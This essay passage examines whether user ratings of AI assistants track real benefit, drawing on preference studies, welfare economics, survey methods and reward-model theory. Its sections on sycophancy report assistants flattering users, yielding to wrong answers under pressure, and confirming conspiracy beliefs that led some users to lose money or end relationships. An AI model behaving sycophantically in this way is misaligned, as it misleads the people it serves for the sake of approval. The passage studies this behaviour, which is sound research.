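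Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who said they cared more about a quality gave it more weight in their ratings. They measured each quality by features that a computer can count, such as cautious phrases for safety, or numbers and capitalised words for informativeness. At first there seemed to be almost no connection. People whose stated priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher gave it only 0.09 points more weight on average, and the true figure could easily be zero.

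When the researchers instead measured the qualities by other participants' opinions of each model, the average rose to 0.93 points and was clearly above zero. People who said they cared about creativity, for example, would tend to favour models that others found creative. So part of the apparent gap between what people say and what they reward came from how the researchers had first measured the qualities. The second measure also has a weakness, since models that did well on one quality usually did well on the others. But the connection disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, which suggests that participants were not just favouring good models in general.

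Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. It therefore seems better to ask someone a specific question, such as how long she wants an answer to be, than to ask how much she values helpfulness.

If people have settled priorities, knowing a person's priorities should help predict which of two answers they will prefer. A simple statistical model that treated everyone alike predicted this correctly for 65.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the most useful personal information improved this by only 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model, which still used no information about the individual, improved it by 1.11 points. PRISM-X, a follow-up that brought back 530 of the participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from training on individual preferences.

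Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between people, especially in how much weight they gave to length. But they couldn't measure those differences well for any one person, because most participants had held only about six conversations. When they split each person's conversations in half at random and estimated the person's preferences from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated. They then simulated people whose preferences really did differ by the estimated amount, and found correlations almost as low. So the small gain may be due as much to the shortage of data as to participants wanting much the same thing.

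### How much of the inconsistency is error?

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest when to treat disagreement between raters as error. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least one of them has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they may instead be drawing on different experiences and beliefs. Other tasks, such as describing an ambiguous picture, fall in between.

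Kraus and Kroll also warn against making people agree by giving them overly detailed instructions. They recall a project whose researchers worked hard to sort television programmes consistently by how violent they were. The researchers succeeded, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that, so the agreement was of little use.

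Their distinction is about different people, but one person can also have good reasons to give the same response two different marks. Ana might rate B low in the evening because she wants to finish, and high in the morning because she wants to learn. Both marks may be right if she is judging which response serves her purpose at the time, but at least one is wrong if she is judging which would teach her more. We can't tell which question she was answering from a dataset that records only the person, the prompt, the response and the mark.

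Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the weight people give to features of a response depends a good deal on circumstances. Participants gave length more weight when they had written longer messages or were discussing controversial topics. They also minded refusals less on controversial topics. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a detailed question often needs a longer answer. But we can't assume that all of it is, since some may come from changes of mood or other influences that nobody recorded.

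No one has measured how much of the inconsistency is error. To do so, researchers would have to show a person the same response again, with the same alternatives and for the same purpose. They could also ask her to explain any change. The context may account for it if she says she was in a hurry the first time, but if she can't say what she was judging, she may never have had a view. Her explanation would need some checking, because people readily give plausible reasons that had little to do with their choices.

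### Accuracy and approval

People's settled judgements can also be wrong. A common worry about AI assistants is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. If users approve of flattery, training an assistant on their ratings will tend to make it flatter them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They told the soft-sycophantic persona to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline persona had no special instructions.

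They first tested the personas on factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective persona was still right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline, 44.7 per cent for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7 per cent for the hard-sycophantic one. When nobody argued, all four did about equally well on a separate test of knowledge. The instructions therefore changed how readily the model gave way, but probably not its factual knowledge.

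Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the personas, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona 3.66 on average for respect and the hard-sycophantic one 4.47. The objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline scored 4.41 and 4.26. People did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic.

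In a second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one about the wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. An AI grader that did not know which persona had helped marked the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the quality of the final versions did not differ detectably between personas.

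Naveed and Fain conclude that there is a gap between accuracy and approval, since people gave lower ratings to the persona that stood by its correct answers. But this doesn't show that any participant misjudged the help they received, because the researchers measured accuracy with factual questions, approval in policy discussions, and results in a writing task that different people did. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell from this whether users would prefer a less accurate answer to the question they had asked.

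They also couldn't separate disagreement from tone. Someone who gave the objective persona a low mark for respect may have accurately reported how it treated her. People who used that persona in the writing study did not end up with detectably better emails, so they had no strong reason to put up with it.

It is also unclear whether losing confidence was good for the participants. They became less sure of their opinions in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6 per cent with the baseline. That would be an improvement for someone who had been too sure, but nobody measured how sure the participants should have been.

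### Advice that people like and may regret

A stronger test would measure both approval and a consequence of the same advice in the same people. Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this for advice about conflicts with other people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants given a sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again than those given a less sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

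These participants approved of advice that made them less willing to make peace, but to conclude that the advice was worse *for them*, we have to assume they would have gained from making peace. That is plausible for most quarrels between friends, but not for someone whose friend regularly takes advantage of her. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people were willing to do, not how their relationships turned out. Some of the harm would also fall on the other person, who may deserve an apology whether or not the user gains by making one.

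In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that might lead a user to form false beliefs, let Claude make value judgements for her, or hand over personal decisions, such as what to say to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

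They then looked at conversations that users had rated, and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three kinds. Most of these conversations showed only a risk of harm, so this is not yet evidence that people approve of being harmed. The ratings also came only from users who chose to leave one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect a conflict between short-term preferences and long-term interests, but that it might also show that people really want to defer. If Ana has thought about it and wants someone else to choose her words, her approval may be reasonable.

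In some conversations, the researchers found signs of actual harm. In about 50, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it. Some wrote that "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their intuition. In about 50 others, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had confirmed, and appeared to have acted on them. Some had ended relationships or lost money, but most still believed what Claude had told them.

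If developers asked for a second rating a week later, the users who sent the messages could correct their first one. This would not work for someone who still believes that the police are watching her and is grateful to Claude for helping her see it. Her second rating would probably be as high as her first, so someone would have to find out whether the police were really watching her. We also can't tell how common either problem is, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

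### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives a clearer example of users being wrong (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

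METR's result is stronger evidence of error than a low rating for a polite but disagreeable assistant, because METR measured the same thing the programmers had estimated. The programmers said that AI saved them time, and they could be wrong about that even if they had thought carefully and would have said the same the next day.

The slowdown finding applies only to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, its estimates for later tools pointed towards a speed-up, although the margins of error included no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they would have hated to do unaided. If AI helped most with those tasks, the estimates would understate the speed-up. So we can't tell from the follow-up whether programmers still overestimate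 the time they save. People who value a tool highly may be the least willing to join an experiment that takes it away.

### What a test can correct

METR could show that the programmers were wrong because the programmers had made a definite claim about time. A thumbs-up is vaguer. A user who gives one may mean that the answer was correct, saved her time or was kind, or just that she was glad to be finished. To show that she was mistaken, researchers need to know what she was claiming and have another way to check it. Without both, as in PRISM, they can show that her ratings are unstable, but not that she was wrong about what helped her.

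A measured outcome can also leave out what the user cared about. A programmer might accept that he was slower with AI and still prefer to use it because the work was less tiring. METR's timings could refute a claim that AI made him faster, but not his claim that the tool was good for him. Learning that he was slower could still change his mind if he had liked the easier work only because he thought it took no extra time. Similarly, the AI grader in Naveed and Fain's study scored the quality of an email, but did not assess whether its author now felt able to complain to her landlord.

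Users could then explain away any bad result by saying that they had wanted something else. Researchers can make this harder by asking them beforehand what they want. Suppose Ana first says that she wants to be able to find this kind of fault herself, then reads response A and says that she now can. If she fails next week's test, she was wrong about something she had said mattered to her. The tutor may fairly point this out the next time she wants to rate an answer highly for teaching her something.

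But the test would measure only her debugging, not what she gained from a free evening. If the tutor instead measured how rested she was the next morning, A might score higher.

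## Can help to one person be compared with help to another?

Suppose careful tests have convinced everyone that B is better for Ana and A is better for Ben. The company that runs the assistant may still have to choose a default for when people paste in a broken function without saying what they want. The assistant can start with finished code, like A, or with a hint, like B, and either default will serve one of them worse. Knowing which response is better for each person doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't tell the company how much each gains or how much that gain matters compared with the other's. For that, the company needs an *interpersonal comparison*, a claim that one person gains or loses more than another.

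### Robbins's doubt

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins helped persuade his colleagues that interpersonal comparisons had no scientific basis. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) quotes Robbins's 1938 claim that "no common denominator of feelings is possible". Ben can see which response Ana chooses and how long she would wait for it. But even if each would wait ten minutes for the response they prefer, we can conclude that they gain equally only by assuming that ten minutes matter as much to Ana as to Ben, which is another interpersonal comparison.

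Robbins objected to presenting such comparisons as science, which leaves people free to make them as value judgements. Some readers take him to have held that the comparisons are meaningless, but he did not go that far, as an article on the economics website Mises Wire points out. In his comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted in 1997), he described the practical implications of his differences with another economist, Roy Harrod, as "very slender".

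Sen thinks economists gave up too much. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. Sen also points out that we can compare people's lives by more than their feelings, and that rough comparisons are often enough.

### What each kind of information permits

Suppose we write down how well off Ana and Ben would be under each default. Economists call such numbers *utilities*.

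| | Default A | Default B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

A has the higher total. But if all we know about Ana is how her own options compare with each other, we have no reason to prefer her numbers to 4 and 10, which express the same values in smaller units. She still does better with B, but the totals are now 13 for A and 14 for B. B now has the higher total, although nothing about Ana or Ben has changed.

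In an earlier lecture, *On Weights and Measures* (1977), Sen treated principles for judging social welfare as limits on the information that a judgement may use. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain how to apply this idea by asking, for each kind of information, which changes to the numbers representing well-being would preserve it. An acceptable rule must produce the same judgement before and after any such change.

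If we know only how each person *orders* the options, we can replace the numbers for her utility with any others in the same order. Blackorby and Bossert report that hardly any rule gives the same result after every such replacement. If we also require that an option better for everyone should win, and that tiny changes in utility should not change the result abruptly, the only rules left are those that always follow one particular person, whatever happens to everyone else. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

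Knowing how large each person's gains are compared with her own other gains doesn't help until we can connect one person's scale with another's. When we compare two options, each person has just two numbers, and we can turn them into any other two in the same order by stretching and shifting her scale. For example, Ana's 2 and 5 could become 0 and 100.

Now suppose we know that a point on Ana's scale is worth a point on Ben's, but don't know where either scale starts. We can then compare *differences*, and add up gains and losses. If we move from default A to default B, Ana gains 3 points and Ben loses 5, so A is better by 2. If we add 10 to both of Ana's numbers, A is still better by 2. But we can't tell who is worse off, because under A, Ana has the lower number before we add the 10 points and Ben has it afterwards.

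Utilitarians choose the option with the highest total utility, so they need to compare one person's gains and losses with another's. Sen objects that they ignore how the total is distributed. If a disability prevents someone from getting much enjoyment out of income, the utilitarian rule gives her less income than other people, even though she is already worse off.

Alternatively, we may know who is better off than whom, but not by how much. *Levels* are then comparable, and we can choose the default under which the worst-off person does best. The worst-off person is Ana with 2 under A and Ben with 4 under B, so B is better. If we relabelled Ben's 9 as 6, everyone would stay in the same order and B would still be better by this rule. But the totals would change from 11 and 9 to 8 and 9, so we can't rely on them. According to Blackorby and Bossert, if the rule must also treat everyone impartially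 and meet the two earlier requirements, it has to follow a single position, such as the worst-off or the best-off.

If we can compare both levels and differences between people, more rules are available, and we can use either the total or the position of the worst-off. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) argues that the available rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues.

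Some decisions don't require an exact rate of exchange between two people's scales. Sen's example is the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from it than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match his utilities one for one with theirs. In the table, A has the higher total as long as one of Ana's points is worth less than about 1.67 of Ben's. The company can therefore choose A by this rule if it is sure that the rate is at most 1.5, but not if the rate could be anywhere between 1 and 3. Either way, it needs some basis for judging the rate.

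### Imagining being the other person

The economist John Harsanyi thought that preferences could provide a way to make this comparison. Ana's tutor can ask himself whether he would rather be Ana, with her ambitions and her tiredness that evening, and get the hint, or be Ben, with his deadline, and get the code. Philosophers call the answers *extended preferences* because they are about a person's characteristics as well as her circumstances.

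Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that we could use these preferences to compare Ana with Ben only if different people shared them, and he doubts that they do. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's character and even an academic's conditions in Britain, than a financial adviser with an adviser's character and conditions, because he values the slight chance of contributing to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

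Harsanyi argues, in Broome's reconstruction, that differences in people's preferences must have causes, such as upbringing and education. We can include all these causes in the description of each life. People subject to the same causes will have the same preferences, so a single formula, based on the laws of psychology, covers everybody's extended preferences. Harsanyi took this to show that people share one ranking of lives.

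Broome thinks this confuses the cause of a preference with its object, and he gives a simple example. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on her age, t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

If c is 100 and e is 10, then with logarithms to base 10 her utility is 1.2 at the age of 20 and 1.5 at 50. This doesn't mean she would like to be older. We could multiply the formula by 100/t, which doesn't change her preferences between comfort and excitement at any age. Her utility would then be 6 at 20 and 3 at 50. The formula gives a separate ranking for each age but no way to compare one age with another. Similarly, Harsanyi's formula gives a separate ranking for each kind of person. When Broome considers the adviser's life, including her love of luxury, he still judges it by his own values.

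Broome also discusses another argument he finds in Harsanyi. If the tutor imagined having all of Ana's characteristics, nothing of the tutor would be left. That life would therefore be exactly as good for him as for Ana, and the same is true of anyone else who imagines it. So if everybody prefers what would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. Whether Ana gains more than Ben can hardly depend on what the tutor prefers. Harsanyi could count only rational and well-informed preferences, but Broome sees no reason to think that he or the financial adviser must be irrational or badly informed. They have different values, and he doubts that either life must be better than the other.

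Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, defends a revised version of Harsanyi's approach. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think extended preferences make more sense than critics have supposed, but still don't give preference theories a promising way to compare people's well-being. Broome himself has no doubt that we can do so. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he concludes that we should give up the view that all our information about well-being comes from preferences.

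Imagining oneself in someone else's place can still help when nearly everyone would give the same answer. Few people would rather be a Roman whose house burns down than Nero without his fire. But when assessors disagree about whether they would rather be Ana with a hint or Ben with finished code, we learn about the assessors' values, and we could not learn which user gained more by averaging their answers.

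### Urgency

We usually compare people's claims on our help without asking how strongly they want things. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that we seem to use an objective standard when we judge how *urgent* a claim is. He calls a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. A shared view of what is important can therefore be objective in his sense even if it depends on people's attitudes. In his best-known example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but it doesn't follow that other people have as strong a reason to help him build it as to help him get enough to eat.

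Suppose Ben is working on a program that pays forty people's wages, and Ana is fixing a game she wrote for fun. Most people would say Ben's claim is more urgent, even if Ana cares more about her game than he does about the payroll. If Ana instead had to pass tomorrow's test to stay at college, and Ben only wanted to finish before lunch, her claim would be more urgent.

Urgency is also a better measure than desire for people who have learned to expect little. Sen describes how a very poor person, or a wife in a society that treats women as inferior, may adjust her desires to what she can get. If we measured her loss by her desires or pleasure, it would look small, but her claim to enough food or freedom is just as strong. Similarly, a user who has come to expect useless answers still needs a good one just as much.

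Scanlon, however, thinks the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and may be circular. For example, we might argue that food is more urgent than a monument because it matters more to a decent life. That argument is circular if we decided what a decent life is by asking which needs other people ought to meet.

It is also unclear whose view of importance should count. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve looks for a public standard of welfare for a society whose members disagree. He thinks each person should be able to recognise in it, as far as is reasonable, what she wants for herself and how much it matters to her, and that it should also take account of reasonable disagreement. The man with the monument would have good reason to complain that a standard based on urgency fails to reflect how much the monument matters to him. A company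 that uses such a standard has to accept that it will rank some users' deepest concerns below other people's need for food.

### Counting minutes and symptoms

A company can avoid some of these disputes by comparing amounts of something useful that an outsider can measure. If A saves Ben forty minutes and Ana ten, we can tell that it saved Ben more time without looking into their minds. METR compared programmers' working times in this way. Doctors can similarly count how many days two patients go without a fever.

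We make a value judgement when we treat equal amounts as equal benefits. Ten minutes saved may decide whether Ben meets his deadline but only give Ana a little more time for television. Sen raises a similar objection to John Rawls's proposal to judge people's advantage by their *primary goods*, general-purpose resources that are useful whatever someone's aims are. Sen argues that people differ in how well they can turn resources into a good life, so he would look at their *capabilities*, what they are actually able to do and be. For a programming assistant, this would mean asking what each user can do with the time saved.

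Counting only minutes would also ignore Ana's wish to learn. The company could count skill too, but it would then have to decide how many minutes a given improvement in skill is worth. Broome doubts that any objective scale can rank every amount of one good against every amount of another. Sen suggests accepting the comparisons on which different points of view agree and leaving the rest open. If finished code saved Ben more time than it saved Ana and also taught him more, we could say that it helped him more without deciding how to weigh time against skill.

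Many benefits are also hard for others to observe. Only the patient can report how much pain she is in, and only Ana can report how confident she feels. If one person calls "severe" what another calls "moderate", we can't compare their reports directly.

### Correcting for how people use a scale

Survey researchers address this problem with *anchoring vignettes*. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people to rate both themselves and imaginary people described in short stories. Everyone read the same stories, so differences in their ratings of those imaginary people should show how differently they used the scale.

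Suppose Ana and Ben each give an assistant 4 out of 5 for speeding up their work. They also rate the help that three imaginary users received, who got working code after an hour, after twenty minutes and immediately. Ana gives these cases 1, 2 and 3, and Ben gives them 3, 4 and 5. Ana therefore rated the help she received above all three cases, while Ben rated his the same as the twenty-minute case.

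*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes a way to recode such answers by their position relative to the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven possible positions, from below the lowest to above the highest, including a tie with each. Ana's 4 becomes a 7 and Ben's becomes a 4. Some people give two vignettes the same mark or rank them in an unexpected order, so the researchers need extra rules to recode their answers.

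This correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the people in the vignettes. Ben would violate it if he were generous to strangers and strict about his own work. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each vignette as describing the same level of the same thing. Our three cases might meet this assumption for speed, but probably not for helpfulness, because people read that word differently.

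The assumptions often fail in practice. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them on people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia, using self-ratings, vignettes and objective measures of mobility and cognition. Neither assumption held across countries. Within individual countries, vignette equivalence held mostly in the African ones and failed mostly in the Asian ones. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the assumptions are often violated, and tries pictures in place of written descriptions.

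*Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* suggests that reminding people to identify with the person in the vignette, and describing several aspects of that person's health at once, may make response consistency more likely. But few studies have tested the assumption of response consistency, and their results vary.

Even when both assumptions hold, the recoded answers let us compare levels but not differences. We can say that Ana reports a higher level than Ben, but not that the gap between 4 and 5 is as large as the gap between 6 and 7. We could use the answers to find the worst-served user, but we would need a further assumption to add them up. The researchers also make a value judgement when they choose what to ask about. By asking about speed, they treat it as worth comparing.

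### Scoring people on their own goals

Mental health clinics faced this problem in the 1960s, because their patients had very different troubles. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (Kiresuk and Sherman, 1968) came from a clinic in Minneapolis whose outpatients ranged in age from 16 to 80 and in education from less than eighth grade to doctoral study. Giving everyone the same questionnaire would have scored some patients on problems they didn't have. The clinic's therapists objected to being judged by a standard personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic, and one complaint was "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!"

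Under their method, a clinician or a committee sets goals for each patient before treatment and describes a range of possible results for each goal. The most likely result scores 0, the best +2 and the worst −2. At least two of the results must be clear enough for a stranger to judge whether the patient has done better or worse. An old man with no family, for example, might need only the goal of finding a way to visit his friends now that his bus no longer runs. More important goals can have more weight. After a fixed period, perhaps a year, someone who took no part in the treatment scores the results.

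The clinic then combines the patient's scores into one number:

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1−ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the score on a goal, w is its weight, and Σ means the sum over all of the patient's goals. The letter ρ stands for the average correlation between goals, or how much success on one tends to go with success on another. The denominator is the standard deviation that the weighted total would have if each goal's scores had a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by it puts patients with different numbers of goals on a common scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

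Suppose Ana has two goals, each with a weight of 1. She wants to find a similar fault by herself next week and to hand in her program by Friday. She does better than expected on the first, which scores +1, and as expected on the second, which scores 0. Σwx is then 1, Σw² is 2 and (Σw)² is 4. Kiresuk and Sherman suggest assuming that ρ is 0.3, so the denominator is √(0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4) = √2.6, or about 1.61, and T is about 56.2. If Ben does exactly as expected on all his goals, his T is 50.

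Ana's score depends on judgements about what matters to her. If the committee gave finding the fault three times the weight of handing in the program, her score would be about 58.7, and with the weights reversed, about 52.9. Kiresuk and Sherman call the weighting very subjective but include it because therapists think some goals matter more than others. They also admit they have no formal justification for setting ρ at 0.3, although that choice matters less here. With equal weights, Ana's score would be 57.1 if ρ were 0 and 55 if it were 1.

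Goals also differ in difficulty. If Ben's committee had expected less of him, the same results would have earned him more than 50. *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome*, which uses the same formula, notes that the average of 50 and the standard deviation of 10 depend on setting goals without bias. Kiresuk and Sherman warn against comparing scores between programmes that set goals differently. They designed the method to compare treatments by setting goals first and then assigning patients at random, so that each treatment gets a similar share of easy goals. A company could compare two versions of an assistant this way, but it would have much weaker grounds for concluding that Ana, at 56.2, gained more than Ben, at 50.

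Another objection is that the scores from −2 to +2 only rank outcomes, but the formula treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose another user scores +2 on one goal and −1 on the other. Her total is also 1, so her T is 56.2, the same as Ana's. If the step from +1 to +2 is twice as large as the others, her +2 should count as +3, and her T would be 62.4. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists unequal steps among the main criticisms of the method, along with subjective scoring and goals that are too easy or too hard. *Exploring Goal Attainment Scaling Among Occupational Therapy Students* recommends writing the levels so that the steps are roughly equal and asking colleagues to review the goals. That should help, but the colleagues still have to judge what makes two steps equal.

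The evidence on whether the scores are reliable is mixed. *Effectiveness of Family–Professional Collaboration on Functional Goals Achievement of Children*, a randomised study of children with cerebral palsy, cites earlier work that found good reliability and validity. *Use of Goal Attainment Scaling to Measure Educational and Rehabilitation Improvements* reports that reliability and validity are better when families and professionals write the scales together. But critics say it is unknown how well the method measures, because every patient has different scales.

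Two assessors might easily agree that Ana found the fault by herself, but that wouldn't show that she would have got a similar score if someone else had chosen her goals. Kiresuk and Sherman therefore recommended that, at first, two committees independently set goals for the same patients. They expected the scores to agree because they thought patients who improve tend to improve generally, but they left this to be tested in practice.

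Who does the scoring also matters. *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure* found that therapists' ratings of their patients' progress predicted other outcomes poorly. Patients' own ratings agreed with most other measures of treatment outcome, but not with how well patients were coping in the community overall. *Goal-Attainment Scaling as a Method for Evaluating Mental Health Programs* warns that too much optimism about therapy can distort the scores, and suggests checking them against outside measures.

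The method's largest value judgement is to count everyone's progress towards their own goals equally. A burglar who opens a safe faster than expected gets the same +1 as Ana gets for finding her fault. A patient whose +1 means leaving the house for the first time in years scores the same as someone whose +1 means sleeping slightly better. Kiresuk and Sherman expected reviewers to notice frivolous or inappropriate goals. A company could reject the burglar's goal or give more weight to the housebound patient's, but it would then be judging how important people's goals are, as Scanlon does, without guidance from the formula.

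## What does a score averaged over many users measure?

Setting goals for each user takes time and requires a committee, so companies usually ask many people which response they prefer and combine their choices into a score. Suppose 100 people with the same faulty function compare responses A and B, and 60 pick A. The company can learn different things from this result depending on what those people were judging.

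The raters may all have been trying to answer the same factual question, such as which response correctly identifies the fault. If only A does, the 40 who picked B were wrong, and combining the votes helps to correct their errors. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 in his *jury theorem*. Suppose each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 11 raters is then right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 per cent. With enough raters, the figure gets as close to 100 per cent as we like.

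By the same theorem, if each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. If all the raters learned the same false rule from the same textbook, 101 of them may be no better than one. Participants in the PRISM study tended to prefer longer answers. If most raters choose a wrong response because it is longer, adding raters will only make the company more confident in it.

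Alternatively, each person may have been judging which response was better for herself. Sixty may have needed finished code and 40 a hint, in which case all 100 were right. The company has then learned that A serves more of these people than B does. That fact is judgement-independent, and anyone can recount the votes, but it is about the group, and Ana may be one of the 40. If the company knows nothing else about her, it can reasonably guess that A suits her. But if she prefers B, the 60 votes for A are no evidence that she is wrong.

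The jury theorem can still apply to questions about one person's good. If 101 tutors each judge whether B is better for Ana, they are all answering the same question. Their majority is more reliable than any one of them if they judge independently and are right more often than not. But when a company asks 101 users which response they prefer, each user answers a different question, about their own preference.

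The company can't tell from a count of 60 to 40 which of these happened. Asking the same people again would reveal some of the guessing, but someone who misunderstands the code may make the same mistake twice.

### How votes become scores

Most reward models and many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every vote as a noisy sign of a single underlying quality. For two options, A and B, A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of the odds that people pick A over B. If 60 out of 100 people pick A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than B's.

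*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) says that fitting one such model to many people's votes constructs a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain all the votes. One of its examples is Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the AI models by their Bradley–Terry scores.

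The mythical user's preferences can differ greatly from what is best for real users on average. Suppose we could measure how much each response is worth to each of the 100 people, from 0 to 1, and that everyone votes for the response worth more to them:

| Users | Value of A | Value of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.94 | |

A wins by 60 votes to 40, which puts it 0.41 ahead on the Bradley–Terry scale, but B has a much higher mean value. The 60 people who voted for A would lose very little if they got B, while the 40 who voted for B would get nothing from A. The 0.41 gap depends only on how the vote split, so it would be the same whether the 60 valued B at 0.99 or at 0.

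Comparing means, unlike counting votes, requires us to compare one person's gains with another's. We have to assume that a tenth of a point is worth as much to one user as to another, and that needs the same defence as any interpersonal comparison. Here the assumption can be wrong by a wide margin without changing the result, because A would have the higher total only if a point were worth more than about 6.7 times as much to each of the 60 as to each of the 40.

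### Majorities that go round in circles

With three responses, there may be no majority favourite. Suppose response C is a long lesson on how the whole function works, and the users form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a deadline | A (code) | B (hint) | C (lesson) |
| People learning to debug | B (hint) | C (lesson) | A (code) |
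| People checking a colleague's work | C (lesson) | A (code) | B (hint) |

Two thirds of the users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each group in the table has a sensible ranking, but whichever response the company chooses, there is another that most users prefer. If the company compares each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, because each wins half its comparisons. A reader who saw only those scores might think that users didn't care which response they got.

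Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever way of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, and we want a rule that turns their rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
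- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority rule can still pick a response if most users prefer it to each of the others, so the theorem doesn't show that every vote ends in a cycle. The theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, and some rules that also compare people's gains avoid its conclusion. But anyone who combines rankings alone has to give up one of the conditions, and which one they give up depends partly on what they judge to be a fair or useful result.

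### What a reward model counts

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to many people's votes give up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, often without knowing it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's votes but isn't given to the model, such as who the rater is, what she needs, or how she understood the instructions. They proved that if developers compare every pair of responses equally often, the learned scores rank the responses in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of votes against the others.

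The proof is easiest to understand without the small correction that keeps the scores from growing too large. When the model fits the votes as well as possible, its predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted share of the votes against every opponent, so it must have won more votes overall.

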